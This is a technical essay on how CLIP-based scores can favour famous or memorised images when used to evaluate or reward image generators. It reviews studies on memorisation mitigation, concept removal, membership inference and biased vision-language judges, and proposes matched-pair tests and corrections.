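A mitigation method can also make the image fit the prompt less well. *Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Generative Models via Sharpness of Probability Landscapes* (2024) argues that methods which alter the prompt's vectors or the generator's attention to it weaken the prompt's influence. Its own method changes only the starting noise, and the paper reports better SSCD and CLIP scores. However, another noise-based method had the lowest CLIP score, 0.256, of the six in *You Don't Need All That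 Attention* when tested with exact copies.

The trade-off also appears when researchers cause the copying themselves. *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 200 LAION pairs, each repeated 200 times. The repetition did not change how often CLIP had trained on the same images, but settings that suppressed copying more strongly still tended to lower CLIP's score. By contrast, *Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention* (2024) applied a method during fine-tuning that reduced similarity to about 0.2 with a negligible effect on CLIP's score.

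LAION's CLIP filter could also produce a drop, because English image-caption pairs had to score at least 0.28 before Stable Diffusion trained on them. An exact copy reproduces an image that passed this filter with its caption, while a new image for the same prompt has not been filtered.

Some prompts also leave little room for a good alternative to the copied picture. One of Kim and No's examples is "Living in the Light with Ann Graham Lotz", which appears to be a programme title. The copied picture may show the host or the printed title, either of which CLIP could match to the prompt. A different picture that shows neither would deserve a lower score. Human ratings of the images before and after mitigation would help show how much of the drop in score is deserved, but none of these studies reports such ratings alongside CLIP's scores.

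### Removing an artist, a character or a logo

Concept removal changes a generator so that it no longer produces a named subject or style. Garg and Tiwari (2024), in *Unmasking the Veil*, repeated an earlier method on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The method trains the generator to respond to a prompt for a Van Gogh, for example, as it would to a prompt for a painting in general. They checked the results with CLIP's ViT-B/16 and counted a lower score for the removed concept as success.

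An exposure effect would therefore make removing a famous artist's style look more thorough than removing a little-known artist's. Suppose that removing Van Gogh's style lowers the score from 0.33 to 0.25, and removing a little-known painter's lowers it from 0.29 to 0.25 (invented figures). The score fell twice as far for Van Gogh, but both styles may be completely gone. Garg and Tiwari warn that no threshold can mark a removal as successful, because other changes in the image also affect the score. Their average scores for styles and objects came from only 25 images each.

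In their experiment with the Starbucks logo, they adapted the method to remove trademarks. The logo disappeared from the images, but the CLIP score did not fall drastically. They explain that CLIP compares the whole image with the whole prompt, so an image of a coffee cup can still match most of the text. A researcher who looked only at the score might conclude that the removal had failed. The score for logos in general also fell, which suggests that the generator had partly lost the ability to draw any logo.

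The Starbucks result suggests that a famous detail may add little to the score when the prompt describes a whole scene, but it doesn't show whether an obscure logo would add less. The other subjects targeted for removal included Grumpy Cat, an internet celebrity, and the *Star Wars* robot R2-D2, which are also famous. Describing R2-D2 without naming it did not bring the robot back. Comparing famous and little-known subjects would require removing both and having people confirm that each was gone.

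### When the generator and the judge share CLIP

Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses OpenAI's CLIP text encoder to turn a prompt into vectors, so a generator and the CLIP score used to evaluate it may share a component. Kim and No trace much of the generator's copying to the way it uses those vectors. The encoder's input has 77 positions. The prompt sits between a start marker and an end marker, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 fills the remaining positions by repeating the end marker. A prompt of 15 word fragments is therefore followed by an end marker and 60 repeats of it.

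CLIP's training directly optimises only the vector at the end marker, which has to represent the whole sentence. Stable Diffusion uses the vectors at all 77 positions, and those at the repeated end markers are nearly identical to the optimised one. Kim and No tested the vectors' influence by replacing some of them with zeros. Zeroing only the vector at the first end marker barely changed the image, which had an SSCD similarity of 0.95 to the original output. Zeroing only the vectors at the repeats reduced the similarity to 0.07, while zeroing only those for the prompt's words reduced it to 0.42, so the repeats had more influence than the words.

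Filling the empty positions with exclamation marks instead reduced the SSCD to 0.14. Kim and No also point out that Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose text encoder already fills empty positions this way, rarely makes exact copies. They consider this the main reason the newer model copies less, but it was also trained on data with fewer duplicates, so the comparison doesn't separate the two causes.

These results don't show that CLIP memorised the copied images. Its text encoder produces a distinctive vector for the prompt, which it could do even if CLIP's training data had never contained the image. Stable Diffusion's own weights then turn that vector into a particular image. CLIPScore uses only the vector at the end marker, so the repeated markers do not inflate the score. Whether the copied image gets an inflated score depends on CLIP's own training pairs.

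The shared encoder can also lead the generator and the judge to make the same error on a prompt. If the encoder has learned nothing about the local boxer's name, its vector for "a portrait of" him may encode little more than a portrait of a man. The generator then draws some other man, and a judge with the same encoder has no basis for giving the picture a lower score. A different version of OpenAI's CLIP has different weights, but it was trained on the same dataset and may not have learned the name either. An evaluation could therefore miss a generator's failures on obscure subjects even if CLIP gave famous subjects no bonus.

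### Using CLIP to detect another model's memory

CLIP scores can also be evidence of what another model was trained on. Li, Lu and colleagues tested this with LLaVA-1.5, a generative vision-language model, in *Single-Sample Black-Box Membership Inference Attack against Vision-Language Models* (2026). They asked it to describe 300 pictures from its training data and 300 others, then computed the CLIP cosine similarity between each picture and its description. The training pictures scored higher on average, with an AUC of 0.821. A threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the other pictures correctly flagged 33.7% of the training pictures. On the largest version of the test set, the AUC fell to 0.760.

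Li and colleagues attribute the gap to LLaVA's memory, which they think helps it describe pictures from its training data more precisely. But CLIP's own exposure could also contribute. OpenAI released CLIP in 2021, so CLIP cannot have trained on the non-members, which date from after January 2024, but it may have trained on some of the older member pictures. CLIP is unlikely to have memorised a picture together with LLaVA's description, because the descriptions are new. However, if exposure to a picture raised its cosine similarity with any suitable text, the members would score higher even if LLaVA described both groups equally well.

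Li and colleagues replaced CLIP with three similar encoders and got AUCs of 0.807 to 0.816 for LLaVA, so the result doesn't depend on one particular version of CLIP. But all four encoders are older than the non-member pictures and could have trained only on the member ones, so changing the encoder doesn't remove this difference in possible exposure. The non-member pictures may also show different things or be harder to describe.

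Results for other models add to the doubt. Samples from the same collection gave AUCs of 0.736 for GPT-4 and 0.738 for Claude 3 Haiku, although neither company has published the training data needed to confirm which pictures were members. If the same pictures score higher whichever model describes them, part of the gap may come from the pictures or from CLIP. LLaVA's higher AUC could still reflect its own memory. To check, people could write equally accurate captions for both groups, which CLIP would then score. If the older pictures still scored higher, LLaVA's memory could not explain that gap, although differences between the pictures still might.

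## Testing for the exposure effect and correcting it

None of the studies described so far compares raw CLIP scores for famous and obscure subjects while holding the other causes of a high score fixed. Researchers could run this test with photographs, publicly available models and a training set that anyone can search. The result would help them choose a correction, because each correction removes a different kind of bias.

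### Matching subjects and photographs

The test pairs each famous subject with an obscure one of the same type, such as two churches of similar age, size and style. This removes differences in score caused by subject matter, which can be large. In Castro and colleagues' data, pictures of food scored about 0.04 to 0.05 higher. YearGuessr, the collection of building photographs with page views, could supply many of the pairs.

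The photographs need to match in viewpoint, light, sharpness and how much of the frame the building fills. Otherwise, famous churches might score higher because professionals photograph them more often. The photographs also need to be free of signs and watermarks, because CLIP can read a name that appears in the picture.

The captions for the two buildings should be equally specific. The word "church" in a name helps CLIP match the caption to the image even if the building was not in its training data, so both names should contain the word or neither should. People who know both buildings can then confirm that the captions are equally accurate.

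One pair of buildings is weak evidence of an exposure effect. If the CLIP score gap within pairs has a standard deviation of 0.05 (an invented figure), 200 pairs give about an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of 0.01.

### Three texts for every picture

CLIP then scores each photograph with its building's true name, the other building's name, and a generic description that fits both. The generic description tests whether one picture scores higher regardless of its caption, while the wrong name shows if a name gets high scores even with a picture it doesn't match.

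Suppose the scores for one pair are as follows. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Text | Famous building | Obscure building |
|---|---|---|
| True name | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| "A photo of a stone church" | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Using the name instead of the generic text adds 0.07 for the famous building and 0.03 for the obscure one. The difference of 0.04 would add 0.10 to a CLIPScore. The two pictures score the same with the generic text, so it's probably not the case that the famous one is just clearer or gets a bonus with every text. Two opposite effects could still cancel out, for instance if the famous church looked less like a typical church but CLIP gave its much-copied photograph a bonus.

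The wrong names help to explain the remaining 0.04. Both patterns below fit the scores above.

| Pattern | Famous name, right picture | Famous name, wrong picture | Obscure name, right picture | Obscure name, wrong picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP recognises the famous building | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| The famous name scores highly with any church | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

In the first pattern, CLIP has learned to match the famous name to its building but has learned no comparable match for the obscure name. In the second, it has learned neither match, and the famous name would raise the score by the same amount on a picture of the wrong church. Real scores could reflect a mix of the two.

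Neither pattern shows that exposure caused the gap. The famous church may have an unusual shape that CLIP could learn from only a few pictures. The scores also don't show whether CLIP memorised this photograph or learned to recognise the building from thousands of other photographs.

### Separating the photograph, the count and the fame

New photographs can show whether the score depends on memorised ones, because a picture taken in 2026 cannot be in the training data of a model released in 2021. If new photographs of the famous church also score 0.33 with its name, the score doesn't depend on a memorised photograph. If they score 0.30 while the obscure church stays at 0.29, most of the gap came from the older pictures. The same photographer should photograph both churches with the same camera, so that newer equipment doesn't create a difference. Tourists often stand in the same spot, so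 the researchers should check how closely each new picture resembles its nearest neighbour in the training data.

The next step is to relate the scores to exposure counts. This needs a model trained on an open collection such as LAION-400M, because OpenAI's data remain unreleased. A suitable regression is

s = a + b × log₁₀(1 + n) + c × log₁₀(1 + v) + d × g + h × q + error

Here s is the cosine with the true name, n is the number of training pairs about the building, v is the building's page views, g is the cosine with the generic text, and q is a human rating of how well the name and picture match. The coefficient b estimates how much s changes when exposure rises tenfold. Including v separates the effect of exposure from the effects of other things that come with fame, such as striking architecture. A further term could count exact copies of the test photograph.

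This only works if the sample contains some buildings with many training pairs but few page views, and others with few training pairs but many page views. If the two logarithms have a correlation of 0.9, the uncertainty in b is about 2.3 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. The counts can also be wrong, because a search for "St Mary's Church" finds hundreds of buildings. Random counting errors of this kind usually pull b towards zero, and the page-view coefficient may then include an effect that exposure caused.

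Repeating the test with a model trained on different data controls for anything about a building that makes every model score it highly. Once both models' scores are on the same scale, researchers can check whether the difference in a building's scores follows the difference in how often it appears in the two training collections. Buildings that are common in one collection and rare in the other are the most useful, but they may be hard to find because concept frequencies are strongly correlated across public collections.

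The strongest evidence would come from splitting the buildings randomly into two halves, then training one model without any pairs about the first half and another without any about the second. This extends the comparison behind CLIPMem from a single pair to every pair about a building. It requires two full training runs, and small models may not behave like OpenAI's.

### Comparing within a prompt and subtracting a baseline

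The correction that takes the least extra compute is to compare only candidates for the same prompt, as GRPO does, so that any bonus they all share cancels out. If the prompt names the famous church and every candidate shows it, the 0.04 bonus makes no difference. Rodriguez and colleagues train their drawing model this way, with 64 attempts for each of 32 input images, or 2,048 drawings per step. The comparison adds almost no compute because the training method already needs several attempts per input. To compare finished systems, an evaluator can count the prompts on which each one scores higher. However, the correction doesn't remove a near-copy's advantage over other candidates for the same prompt, and it doesn't make scores comparable across prompts.

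Subtracting a baseline from the CLIP score allows comparisons between prompts. One candidate is the alignment score behind CLIPMem, although Wang and colleagues use it to measure memorisation and not as a reward. It subtracts the picture's average cosine similarity with unrelated texts and the text's average cosine similarity with unrelated pictures, which removes any bonus that either one gets regardless of what it is paired with.

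In the church example, subtracting each name's score with the wrong church helps only if the famous name scores highly with any church. The result is then 0 for both buildings. If CLIP recognises the famous church, the result is 0.04 for that building and 0 for the obscure one, and subtraction cannot supply the knowledge of the obscure building that the model lacks.

Some related evidence suggests that a baseline can improve a reward. Rocamonde and colleagues used a neutral sentence to discard irrelevant parts of the image vector, which helped to smooth the reward in a simulated driving task, but they didn't test this on famous subjects. Correcting scores with reference texts adds little computation, since a system can store the reference vectors and reuse them. With 1,000 reference texts and vectors of 512 numbers, each picture needs about half a million extra multiplications, far fewer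 than CLIP needs to encode it. However, a generator can raise the corrected score by making a picture that matches the reference texts badly, even if it matches the prompt no better.

### Averaging several models

Models trained on different data may have different exposure biases, which would partly cancel in an average:

S(x, t) = (1/M) Σₘ [cosₘ(x, t) − μₘ] / σₘ

M is the number of models, and μₘ and σₘ are the mean and standard deviation of model m's cosines on a common set of pairs. Without this rescaling, the model with the widest spread of cosines would dominate.

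Averaging helps less when the models' errors are more similar. If the exposure error varies between subjects by the same amount in every model, and any two models' errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging M models multiplies the standard deviation of the error by √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M). Four models with uncorrelated errors would halve it. At a correlation of 0.8, four models would reduce it by only 8%, and an unlimited number by 11%. The correlation could well be high, because subjects like the Eiffel Tower are common in any large collection of web pictures. Averaging might work better against the bonus for a particular photograph, if its copies are numerous in one collection and rare in another.

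DreamSim is a partial precedent for combining models. Rodriguez and colleagues use it as a reward when their model has to redraw a picture. It joins the image vectors of OpenAI's CLIP, an open version of CLIP and DINOv2, then passes the result through another learned layer. But it compares two pictures, not a picture with a text, and Rodriguez and colleagues didn't use it to correct for exposure. Averaging M similar models takes about M times as much computation as a single score, and more if the models need training first.

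### Rewarding the gain after a short adaptation

Ren (2026), in *Seeking the Unfamiliar but Memorable*, proposes a reward for creativity that works against familiar pictures more directly. It gives a high score to a picture that CLIP matches poorly at first but can quickly learn to match:

R = sim_T − sim₀

Here sim₀ is the cosine between the picture and its prompt before adaptation, and sim_T is the cosine after T steps. CLIP's two encoders stay frozen, and only a small addition to the last layer of the text side changes. The addition's rank, r, limits how far it can move the text vector. The addition is reset before each new candidate. Ren used this reward to steer Stable Diffusion 1.5 by adjusting the prompt's vectors during image generation, and tested it on 20 prompts.

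The table compares the results with ordinary sampling. A picture counts as recognisable if a Qwen vision-language model rated the presence of the requested subject at least 5 out of 10. Distance is the median DINOv2 distance from the recognisable pictures to the nearest of 1,000 ordinary samples. The starting cosines and gains also cover only the recognisable pictures.

| Method | Starting cosine | Gain in cosine | Recognisable pictures | Distance from ordinary samples |
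|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 0.27 | – | 96% | 0.11 |
| Gain reward, r = 4 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 62% | 0.41 |
| Gain reward, r = 8 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 27% | 0.53 |
| Gain reward, r = 16 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 14% | 0.55 |
| Gain reward, r = 32 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 7% | 0.66 |

The reward moved the generator away from its usual pictures, but the generator also failed to show the subject more often as r increased. This follows from the formula, which subtracts the score that measures the match. In an invented example, a picture whose cosine rises from 0.27 to 0.50 gains 0.23, while one whose cosine rises from 0.10 to 0.45 gains 0.35. The second picture may be unfamiliar or just wrong. Ren suggests adding a relevance term to the reward.

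A much simpler change gave similar results. Lowering the guidance setting from 7.5 to 1, which weakens the prompt's influence on the generator, produced recognisable pictures 64% of the time at a distance of 0.47. Both figures are slightly better than those for the gain reward at r = 4, although Ren describes the pictures as blurry and desaturated. At r = 8, the gain reward also took 7.7 seconds per picture, about nine times as long as the 0.86 seconds for ordinary sampling.

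No one has tested the method as a correction for exposure. Ren measured the distance to the generator's own ordinary output, not to famous or much-copied photographs, and no people rated the pictures.

### Changing the training data

Developers who train their own CLIP model can act earlier, by removing duplicates or varying the captions. If they delete 999 of a photograph's 1,000 copies, that photograph gets one thousandth of the training updates. This should weaken any memory of it, but its cosine could rise or fall, because the formula for the lowest possible loss gives an exclusive pair a higher score when it has fewer copies. Deleting copies should help more with memorised images than with frequent subjects, because it leaves the thousands of different photographs of a famous church in place. Finding the copies requires searching the whole collection for near-copies, which Webster and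 colleagues had to do for about two billion images.

The evidence on captions is better. Wang and colleagues trained CLIP on COCO with either one caption per image or five, using one of the five each time the image appeared. They also tried adding generated images. Their later *MultiMem* study used AudioCLIP, a model for sound, images and text, and added random noise to the vectors of the 5% of samples it had memorised most.

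| Change in training | Memorisation, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP: five captions per picture | 0.438 → 0.423 | ImageNet: 63.1% → 64.9% |
| CLIP: five captions and five generated pictures | 0.438 → 0.417 | ImageNet: 63.1% → 64.8% |
| AudioCLIP: noise on the most memorised samples | 0.332 → 0.262 | Retrieval: 36.9% → 43.3% |
| AudioCLIP: noise on random samples | 0.332 → 0.329 | Retrieval: 36.9% → 37.2% |

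The CLIP rows use CLIPMem, and the AudioCLIP rows use MultiMem. Using five captions per picture reduced memorisation by only about 3%, and accuracy rose by roughly twice the reported margin of error. Captions written by GPT-3.5 worked about as well as COCO's own, so developers could apply the method to collections with one caption per picture, though they would have to pay for the extra captions. An earlier method that hid some words in each caption also reduced memorisation, but it lowered accuracy.

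In the AudioCLIP experiments, the choice of samples mattered, since adding noise to random samples did almost nothing. When Wang and colleagues added noise to all samples, accuracy fell and memorisation rose when the standard deviation exceeded 0.1, apparently because the noise destroyed the relation between sound, picture and text.

Removing the most memorised pairs helps only up to a point. When Wang and colleagues trained CLIP on COCO, accuracy rose sharply as they removed up to 100 pairs. Somewhere between 400 and 800 pairs, this began to do more harm than deleting pairs at random. They think the first pairs removed were mostly badly captioned, while later ones were unusual but correct examples that were useful for training.

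All of these models are small, and neither memorisation metric measures the raw score. A model could have a lower average CLIPMem and still score famous churches 0.04 above obscure ones.

### Larger judges and hand-picked references

Another option is to stop using CLIP to score the images. Hugging Face's *Training a coding model to paint watercolours with TRL and OpenEnv* (2026) describes training a language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, to write programs that paint a hibiscus, using a reward based largely on one person's taste. The project's author rated paintings made by four other models and kept 178 of them as references, in two groups labelled "love" and "okay".

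For each new painting, a larger vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-30B, compared it with two references from each group. The judge also had a written description of the qualities to look for, such as soft edges and translucent washes. It made every comparison twice, with the order reversed, to reduce any preference for the painting it saw first. The painting's score was

score = comparisons won / comparisons made

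In the main version, this score had a weight of 0.60, HPSv3 had 0.30, and two simple checks on the code shared the remaining 0.10. Another version swapped the two judges' weights, and a third used HPSv3 without the comparisons.

The references influenced the paintings. In both runs with comparisons, the model won more of them as training went on, and paint coverage roughly doubled (from 0.11 to 0.23 of the canvas in the main version). Coverage barely changed in the run with HPSv3 alone, but that run stopped after 60 steps while the others continued to 110, so the extra training may explain part of the difference.

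A hand-picked reference set replaces the average taste of many people with a standard that its owner can inspect and change. It also introduces a new bias toward the familiar, because paintings score well when they resemble the references. The paintings became more alike in all three runs, which Hugging Face attributes partly to the reference pool having a single subject. The references don't remove the effects of the judge's own pretraining, and HPSv3 comes from the same Qwen family as the judge, so the two scorers may share some errors. The project didn't check how consistently the judge scored the same painting.

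This method takes much more computing, money and labour than a CLIP score. The longer runs took about 34 hours on an H200 graphics processor, most of it spent rendering the paintings. They needed paid access to the judge and another large processor to run HPSv3 throughout. Someone also had to collect and rate the references, and would have to do so again for a new subject or style.

### Judges that favour the familiar answer

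Larger judges can answer from prior knowledge of a subject and overlook what the picture shows. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered images of well-known things, for instance by adding a fifth leg to a dog or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. They then asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini to count the legs or stripes.

All five answered every question about the unaltered subjects correctly. On the altered pictures, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers would have been correct for the familiar version. The average covers seven kinds of task, two of which reveal little about counting familiar things. One asks yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, where guessing gives about 50%, and the other uses newly invented grids. Over the other five, average accuracy was about 9%, ranging from 2.12%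 for animals to 26.25% for chess pieces.

The models' image encoders probably captured the alterations. A simple classifier trained on the encoders' output counted legs with 95.26% accuracy, so the information seems to get lost when the language model forms its answer. Removing the background raised average accuracy to 38.14% and cut the share of familiar answers to 35.12%. Vo and colleagues conclude that the background prompts the models to answer from memory. A plain background also makes small details easier to see, which could explain some of the improvement.

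GPT-5 and Grok-4 did similarly badly in the tests. These are all 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. But size alone didn't help in the two model families compared, Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL, where the larger versions gave familiar answers more often. Models trained specifically to count reached 36.02%, while people working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%.

These experiments test counting, and a judge that scores pictures may behave differently, but one of the questions is close to a judge's task. When asked whether an altered animal or logo had its usual number of legs or stripes, the models correctly answered "no" only 25.11% of the time on average across the seven tasks. A judge with this weakness could approve an ordinary dog when the prompt asked for five legs, or reject a correct picture. A generator trained on its scores would then get little reward for drawing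 the unusual version.

The test with matched buildings would also work for these judges, using the probability of "yes" instead of the cosine. For altered subjects, the control could be an invented logo with the same stripes as the famous one. A judge that miscounts the stripes on both logos is bad at counting, but one that miscounts them only on the famous logo is relying on memorised training data.
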